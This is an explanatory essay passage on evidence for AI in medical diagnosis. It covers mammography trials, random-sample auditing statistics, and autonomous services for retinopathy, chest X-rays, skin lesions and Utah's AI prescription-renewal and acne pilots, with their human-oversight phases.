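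Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This doesn't prove that the screening is better, since some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rates are more informative. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

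The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening leads to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than double reading. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial narrowly succeeded. It doesn't prove that the AI prevents interval cancers. Large and aggressive ones were also less common in the AI group, but the researchers described this difference without testing whether it could be due to chance.

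Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The researchers calculated sensitivity as

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers),

which for the AI group gives 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80 percent. This measure improves whenever screening finds another cancer, including a harmless one. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but only 0.2 fewer between screenings. Double reading would have found some of the remaining 1.2 at the next round, two years later or so, and finding those early may well help the women. Others may be harmless. The trial can't yet say how many there are of each.

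MASAI supports replacing the second radiologist with AI for most women. It is weaker evidence for having a single radiologist work without the software's marks, because the trial tested the marks and the reduced reading together. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University.

Germany allows something similar outside its national programme. In Schleswig-Holstein, between 65,000 and 70,000 women a year who have a higher risk of breast cancer or are suspected of having it go through the regional QuaMaDi scheme, where two radiologists used to assess every mammogram. Since July 2025, the second reading can be dropped if both the AI and the first radiologist find nothing, according to an interview published by the insurer AOK (2025). Patients must consent to the use of AI. The radiologist still has to check every result, including the normal ones, and remains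 liable for it.

Cancer is more common in this group than in ordinary screening. QuaMaDi found about 1,100 cancers in 2022, roughly 16 per 1,000 women, compared with 6 per 1,000 in PRAIM. If the first radiologist and the AI miss the same share of cancers as they would in screening, they will wrongly clear more than twice as many women per 1,000. The scheme therefore needs its own count of interval cancers rather than relying on MASAI's.

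The German breast cancer guideline, Leitlinienprogramm Onkologie's *Mammakarzinom* (2026), says that AI used as a substitute could reduce the work of double reading in screening with at least equivalent results. This is a statement of expert consensus, not a recommendation. DocCheck, a website for health professionals, reports that the guideline group thinks the evidence is good enough to test AI in German screening soon, for example in place of double reading. That seems right to me as a reading of MASAI, but the G-BA would have to change section 16 or make an exception for the test.

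A programme that adopts MASAI's cutoff also has to monitor how well it works. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in the trial with a newer one. The old version gave 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, and the new one gave 93.5 percent of them that score. Under the same rule, the share of these cancers left to a single reader would fall from about 13 to 6.5 percent. This update helps, but another could increase that share. The same software can also perform differently at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that they had to recalibrate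 the threshold.

### Nobody looks at the low-scoring images

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that PRAIM would have needed 57 percent fewer readings if no radiologist had read the images tagged as normal. That is a larger reduction than would be possible if one radiologist read every woman's images.

| Arrangement | Radiologists who look at each image | Number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, as it took place | Two | Unchanged |
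| AI as a third reader | Two | Unchanged, but more consensus conferences |
| MASAI | One, or two at a score of 10 | 44% lower |
| PRAIM, calculated scenario | None for images tagged normal, two for the rest | 57% lower |

In the scenario, the AI group's detection rate is still 16.7 percent higher than the control group's, and its recall rate is 15 percent lower. But the higher detection rate is a poor argument for leaving images unread, because a programme could use the safety net and still have radiologists read every image. It is more useful to compare the cancers radiologists found among the normal-tagged images with the work it took to find them.

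In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, so 1,885 women had a false alarm. Reading one of these examinations took 39 seconds on average. If both readings took that long, the radiologists spent about 3,400 hours on them, or 170 hours per cancer found.

The true number of cancers among these images could be higher than 20, since the radiologists may have missed some too. The tag may have made them less careful. In the control group, where they submitted their reports without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance or to the way radiologists chose between viewers, but too much trust in the tag could also explain it.

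Even 2.3 per 10,000 is small compared with the number of cancers that double reading doesn't find. MASAI's control group had 17.6 interval cancers per 10,000 women, and if the Swiss figure applies there, about five of those were visible on the earlier mammogram.

Leaving out the normal-tagged images might also make radiologists better at reading the others. In PRAIM, about one examination in 160 led to a cancer diagnosis, but it would have been one in 70 without the normal-tagged examinations. Since readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare, they might miss fewer among the remaining images. But each radiologist would need a pool of about 11,500 women to reach the required 5,000 readings a year, so fewer radiologists could take part.

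### Random samples

Checking only the cases that score above a threshold misses any errors that score below it. Someone has to check cases below the threshold to find those errors, and a random sample is enough to estimate how common they are without checking every case.

Suppose doctors check n random cases and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, they need a sample so large that this chance is at most 5 percent:

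(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A regulator would therefore need about 3,000 checked cases with no dangerous errors to show that a new program's rate of such errors is at most 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. If doctors find one error in n cases, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so they would need to check about 47,000 cases to show with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

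At three minutes each, 30,000 checks take 1,500 hours, nearly a year's work for one doctor. The great advantage of sampling is that the same 30,000 checks are enough to bound the error rate of a service of any size. But the errors can still harm patients, and at a million diagnoses a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 serious errors daily.

The rule also assumes that doctors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60 percent, they need 50,000 clean cases instead of 30,000. A clean sample is also weak evidence about small groups. If 2 percent of patients are pregnant, a sample of 30,000 includes about 600 of them, and the error rate among them could still be as high as 1 in 200.

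Breast screening couldn't pass the 1-in-10,000 test for images the AI tags as normal. At the rates in PRAIM, radiologists would find between four and seven cancers in a random sample of 30,000 such images. A programme would have to decide whether that rate is acceptable. It could then watch for a rise by regularly checking smaller samples and tracking interval cancers.

### From mammograms to chatbots

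Mammography software looks for one disease, so a single number can rank all the images. A chatbot's diagnoses can be wrong in many ways, and the most doubtful ones aren't always the most dangerous. Suppose the chatbot gives an 80 percent probability that a woman has a bladder infection and a 97 percent probability that a man with chest pain has strained a muscle. If the most likely alternative is a mild irritation for her and a blood clot in the lung for him, the doctor should look at his case first. A useful score would have to combine the chance of an error with the harm it could do.

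Developers could build such a score, for instance by sending a case to a doctor whenever several models disagree or a dangerous disease remains possible. But they would need cases with known outcomes to set the thresholds. Vara's developers had more than two million images, with biopsies and later screenings to confirm many of the answers. A chatbot's operator seldom finds out what was wrong with a patient. Recovery doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because the patient might have recovered anyway, and a patient who gets worse may go to a hospital that has no contact with the operator.

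MASAI's main result doesn't transfer to chatbots either, because the trial reduced two readers to one for most women, and a chatbot's diagnosis has only one doctor checking it to begin with. Removing that doctor is closer to the PRAIM scenario, which rests on a calculation about standardised images.

The safety net is easier to adopt because it only adds a check, so a mistake in setting it up does less damage. After a doctor approves "strained muscle", a second program could point out that nobody asked about recent long flights. If the alert is wrong, she loses a minute, whereas if a lower threshold is wrong, no doctor sees the man at all. The safety net still needs testing, because too many false alerts would lead her to dismiss them.

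Random sampling needs no score, so it also works for a chatbot, as long as someone finds out what was actually wrong with the sampled patients. Rereading the transcripts isn't enough, because they don't contain the answers to questions the chatbot failed to ask. If the operator of the bladder infection chatbot spent half an hour on follow-up calls and tests for each of 3,000 randomly chosen women, the sample would take 1,500 hours. Finding no serious errors would put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on their rate.

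Errors can go uncounted when women don't answer the follow-up. PRAIM lacked outcomes for about 0.1 percent of its participants, and Lehnen and colleagues lost 16 of 15,372 to follow-up. A study of chatbot users could easily lose one in ten. If 300 of the 3,000 women can't be reached and four of them are in hospital with a kidney infection that the chatbot missed, the study could find no errors even though the error rate in the sample is above 1 in 1,000.

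## Services in which AI acts without a check of each case

A few services already let software decide a patient's case without a doctor's approval, or have permission to do so later. They look for diabetic eye damage, report normal chest X-rays, discharge patients with harmless skin lesions, and renew prescriptions. Some are less independent than their advertising and press coverage suggest.

### Diabetic eye screening

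Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Patients often notice nothing until the damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is hard to treat. They should have regular eye exams, but many don't.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first system in the United States to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. An assistant in a family practice photographs both eyes. The software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that they don't and should come back in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. A doctor orders the test and a specialist examines the patients it refers, but nobody has to look at the other patients' photographs.

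*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of a specialised reading centre, which had more detailed images.

| | Referral | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
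| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

About one all-clear in 23 was wrong. That rate would be alarming for a cancer test, but retinopathy usually develops slowly and the patient is due for another test a year later. If the software's misses were independent, two tests in a row would miss a patient's retinopathy only about 1.6 percent of the time. The misses aren't fully independent, because the same software is used on the same eyes, but the damage may be easier to see by the second test.

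The task suits autonomous software in other ways too. The software tests only for diabetic eye disease, in patients already diagnosed with diabetes. It works with a particular camera, so the photographs resemble those in the trial. If the result is uncertain, it can refer patients to a specialist, whom they should probably have seen anyway. The main danger is that patients take an all-clear to mean that their eyes are healthy, when the software doesn't test for glaucoma or other eye diseases.

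Performance can be much worse in less controlled conditions. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinopathy programs from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent. The companies took part anonymously, so the results don't show how any particular product did, but a hospital can't assume that one retinopathy program is as good as another.

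Referral also burdens patients and nurses. Beede and colleagues (2020) found that a Google system used in Thai clinics rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too poor to assess. Nurses had to retake these images or send the patients to a specialist, who might be far away, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the image.

The best argument for the service is that more patients get examined. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to either an AI eye examination during a routine appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group was examined within six months, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. The trial was small and tested the system on patients younger than the FDA had authorised it for, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

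Even so, American doctors were slow to use these systems. A large insurance database contained only about 15,000 claims for AI retinopathy tests from 2018 to mid-2023 (Wu and colleagues, 2023). Payment may be part of the reason. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a federal proposal to move 21 kinds of medical software, including retinopathy AI, to a new Medicare payment track in 2027. The law firm notes that such software costs a lot to develop but almost nothing per use, so paying for each use could encourage unnecessary tests.

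Autonomous screening also predates the FDA's decision. Since the early 2010s, Scotland's national programme has let simpler image-analysis software clear images without retinopathy, while people still grade the rest.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has held a European certificate for autonomous use since March 2022. It checks adult chest X-rays for 75 kinds of abnormality. If it rules them all out with high confidence, it writes and signs off a normal report without a radiologist reading the image. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. The device is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class.

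The threshold is deliberately cautious. Two studies used ChestLink on existing X-rays. The first used X-rays from Copenhagen-area hospitals (Plesner and colleagues, 2023), and AuntMinnie describes it. The second used X-rays from primary care in the Finnish city of Oulu, and the company summarised it in a press release (Oxipit, 2022).

| | Copenhagen area | Oulu |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 10,000 |
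| Abnormal X-rays passed to a radiologist | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Normal X-rays cleared | 28.0% | 36.4% |

ChestLink misses very few abnormal X-rays because it leaves about two thirds of the normal ones to radiologists. In Copenhagen, it would have cleared 130 of the 1,529 X-rays. Ten of those 130 were abnormal, one of them critically so. One in 13 all-clears was therefore wrong, despite the program's sensitivity of 99.1 percent, partly because 72 percent of the X-rays in the sample were abnormal. The radiologists' original reports had recognised only about 72 percent of the abnormal X-rays.

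ChestLink saves radiologists much more work where most patients are healthy. If only 2,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal and ChestLink performs as it did in Oulu, it clears 2,912 normal X-rays and misses 4 abnormal ones, leaving radiologists with 29 percent fewer X-rays to read. Oxipit says that ChestLink may automate 15 to 40 percent of daily reporting. At the Oulu threshold, it could not reach 40 percent even if every X-ray were normal, because it clears only about 36 percent of normal X-rays. A hospital would need a lower threshold or a better version of the software to reach 40 percent, and the published miss rates would then no longer apply.

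A British study, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. The large sample helps find rare disagreements. But a second program classified the reports. Also, if radiologists overlook as much as they did in Copenhagen, ChestLink's agreement with a report doesn't prove that the X-ray was normal.

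There is much less evidence about hospitals where ChestLink works alone. Oxipit's chief executive expected this to begin in early 2023, according to DOTmed, and reported no clinically relevant errors during pilots. The imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit. Sectra recommends the software on its product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, for departments that already use a semi-autonomous workflow and are ready to take normal X-rays off the radiologists' list. This suggests that autonomy is a later step for customers, so those who have bought the software may not be using it autonomously.

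National law can prevent AI from acting without a check of each case. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* says ChestLink's certificate gives it access to 32 European markets, but a German hospital still needs a doctor's judgement on each X-ray, and British radiation rules are usually read as requiring a trained person's evaluation. Where a hospital may use ChestLink without a doctor checking each X-ray, it should audit a random sample of those the software clears.

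### Skin lesions in Britain

British family doctors send patients with a suspicious mole or sore to hospital urgently, though most don't have cancer. Skin Analytics sells a program called DERM that can sort these patients. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the program classifies it. At hospitals that have switched to autonomous use, patients whose lesions DERM classifies as harmless can be discharged without a dermatologist looking at the photograph, and dermatologists see the others.

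Thomas and colleagues (2023) reported on DERM's use at two English hospitals in 2021 and 2022. Among 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, DERM correctly identified 96.0 to 97.6 percent of the cancers, depending on the version, and roughly 40 to 50 percent of the harmless lesions. Dermatologists still gave a second opinion when DERM proposed a discharge, so the study measured the program's accuracy more than the safety of letting it discharge patients without review.

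If a program with a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 45 percent assesses 10,000 lesions, of which 600 are cancers, it discharges 4,230 patients correctly and 18 with cancer. About one discharge in 240 is therefore wrong. That is a far better ratio than in the eye trial, but each mistake may be much worse. A melanoma can spread within months, and a discharged patient has no follow-up appointment a year later, so she has to know which changes mean she should come back.

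DERM received a European class III certificate in 2025. In May of that year NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended it for three years while the NHS collects more evidence. One open question is whether the program misses skin cancer more often in people with black or brown skin. Skin cancer is rarer among them, so even a large study may include too few cases to tell. The program is unsuitable for some lesions, such as those hidden by hair or under a nail.

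### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's programme for renewing prescriptions is useful here because the state has published its contract with the company Doctronic, and the contract sets out the steps by which doctors are to stop checking each case. The programme can't show whether AI diagnoses safely on its own, because renewing a prescription isn't diagnosing.

In Utah, Doctronic's AI program can renew a patient's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The program then looks up the prescription in a national database and asks whether the medicine works, whether she has side effects and what else she takes. It may not start a medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, the program could renew about 190 medicines,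 and each renewal cost $4.

State and federal law don't allow an AI program to refill prescriptions on its own. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements for a pilot, and that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Press reports disagree about whether doctors are involved in Utah's AI prescription pilot. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reports that the AI renews prescriptions "without a doctor". Becker's also describes a programme without physician involvement, but later in the article says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that people would oversee the early renewals and that the system would later become autonomous. The signed contract,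 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), resolves most of the disagreement.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards |

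The headlines describe what the contract permits later. In April 2026, the state told its medical board in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was still in phase one. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it was still in that phase seven months after it began. Up to then, a doctor had to approve every renewal, so the pilot was an ordinary case of a human in the loop. Fierce Healthcare also reports that doctors will check only 10 percent of cases in phase two, but the contract requires them to check every case.

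The state has since made phase one longer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The state also removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming and is used in some headache pills.

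The change was badly needed, because 250 cases spread over some 190 medicines would be little more than one per medicine. If doctors check 250 cases and find no dangerous error, the 3 ÷ n rule puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2 percent, or about 1 in 83. With 250 cases in each group, the bound for any one group is still 1 in 83, but it applies to a specific kind of medicine, such as blood pressure pills or antidepressants, rather than to all medicines combined. Another 1,000 cases without a dangerous error in phase two would lower the overall bound to about 1 in 400.

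In phase three, doctors would review only a sample of 5 to 10 percent of renewals. At 1,000 renewals a month, a dangerous error that occurred once in 1,000 cases would appear in that sample about once every 10 to 20 months.

### What the early results measure

In Doctronic's results from the first five months, as reported by Fierce Healthcare, the program recommended renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and sent the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and found most of the renewals acceptable, leaving about 20 that neither doctor accepted. Reviewers considered about 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious.

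The agreement rate rose from 91 to 97 percent after a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had disagreed with the program. It could hardly have fallen, because the second doctor saw only those cases. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between clinicians is a fairer standard for the AI than perfect agreement.

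The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, lists no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as at most "minor-to-moderate" risks. It also reports no robust evidence of benefit yet. An outside security test found weaknesses, but the state thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

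Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the program to approve more renewals, while the state calls the program's caution good in its slides. Caution has merit, but refusing a renewal isn't always safe, because a patient who can't renew her blood thinner in time may have a stroke. If the company does make the program more permissive, at least part of the count of checked cases should start again, because doctors checked the more cautious version.

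In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It objected that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making" (quoted in TechTarget). The state refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every decision. This was a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the board's worry about what happens afterwards.

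The program may also lack information that the patient's own doctor has. A patient answering its questions may not remember whether she has had her kidney tests, or may not know the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should depend on access to her health record, and the state's slides list better record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

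Every renewal lists a licensed physician as the prescriber, even in the later phases. The contract protects that physician from disciplinary action based only on being listed, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue, and the company must insure against AI errors or cover the losses itself. This is better than blaming a doctor for a decision she never saw, but it makes her name on the prescription rather misleading.

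### From renewing to diagnosing

In October 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which Nolla Health's app diagnoses mild to moderate acne from photographs of the face and prescribes creams or gels. The state has also authorised Expect Fitness to diagnose pelvic floor problems from a questionnaire and draft exercise plans.

Doctors check an AI app's acne prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). For the next 400 patients, they check prescriptions weekly, after release, and from then on they check at least 10 percent a month. The state requires two doctors to review each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the app must match the reviewers' decisions at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason not to treat the patient, such as pregnancy.

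How strict a zero-miss requirement is depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If only 10 of the first 100 are pregnant or otherwise excluded, and the app stops all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because an app with that miss rate would stop all 10 about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The state could get a better estimate by testing the app on many invented patients who should be excluded.

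Acne is a sensible place to start because the creams usually cause nothing worse than redness or peeling, and patients can see for themselves whether they work. If a severe adverse event occurs, the service returns to full review. The medical board was involved this time and chose a physician who will oversee the reviews.

### What a general chatbot lacks

All these services have a narrow task, and something outside the software usually limits which patients it handles. Patients in diabetic eye screening already have a diagnosis of diabetes, and those whose X-rays reach ChestLink have already seen someone who ordered the X-ray. A general chatbot receives whatever people type. If a man types that he has chest pain, the chatbot has to work out whether it is a strained muscle or an emergency before anyone can say which rules should apply to him.

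A chatbot can fairly safely default to telling patients to see a doctor, but it can't do this too often. If a million people in Germany asked it for a diagnosis every day and it sent a tenth of them to a doctor, that could add 100,000 visits to the roughly 2.2 million daily consultations doctors already hold. It would send far more if it were as cautious as ChestLink, which passes most normal X-rays on to a radiologist.

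Outcomes are even harder to measure for a chatbot, because its operator can seldom check a case afterward. By contrast, an eye specialist can examine the patients a retinopathy program cleared, and a radiologist can reread an X-ray a year later.

Responsibility for errors is the easiest thing to provide. Utah requires insurance and a named physician, and the maker of LumineticsCore carries malpractice insurance for the system. Makers of general chatbots mostly avoid this responsibility by not offering their chatbots for diagnosis. A company could accept it at any time, but an insurer would want to know how often the chatbot is wrong.

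The bladder infection chatbot would resemble Nolla's acne app more than ChatGPT if it had a narrow scope, follow-up tests and insurance, though missing a kidney infection is far more dangerous than choosing the wrong acne cream.
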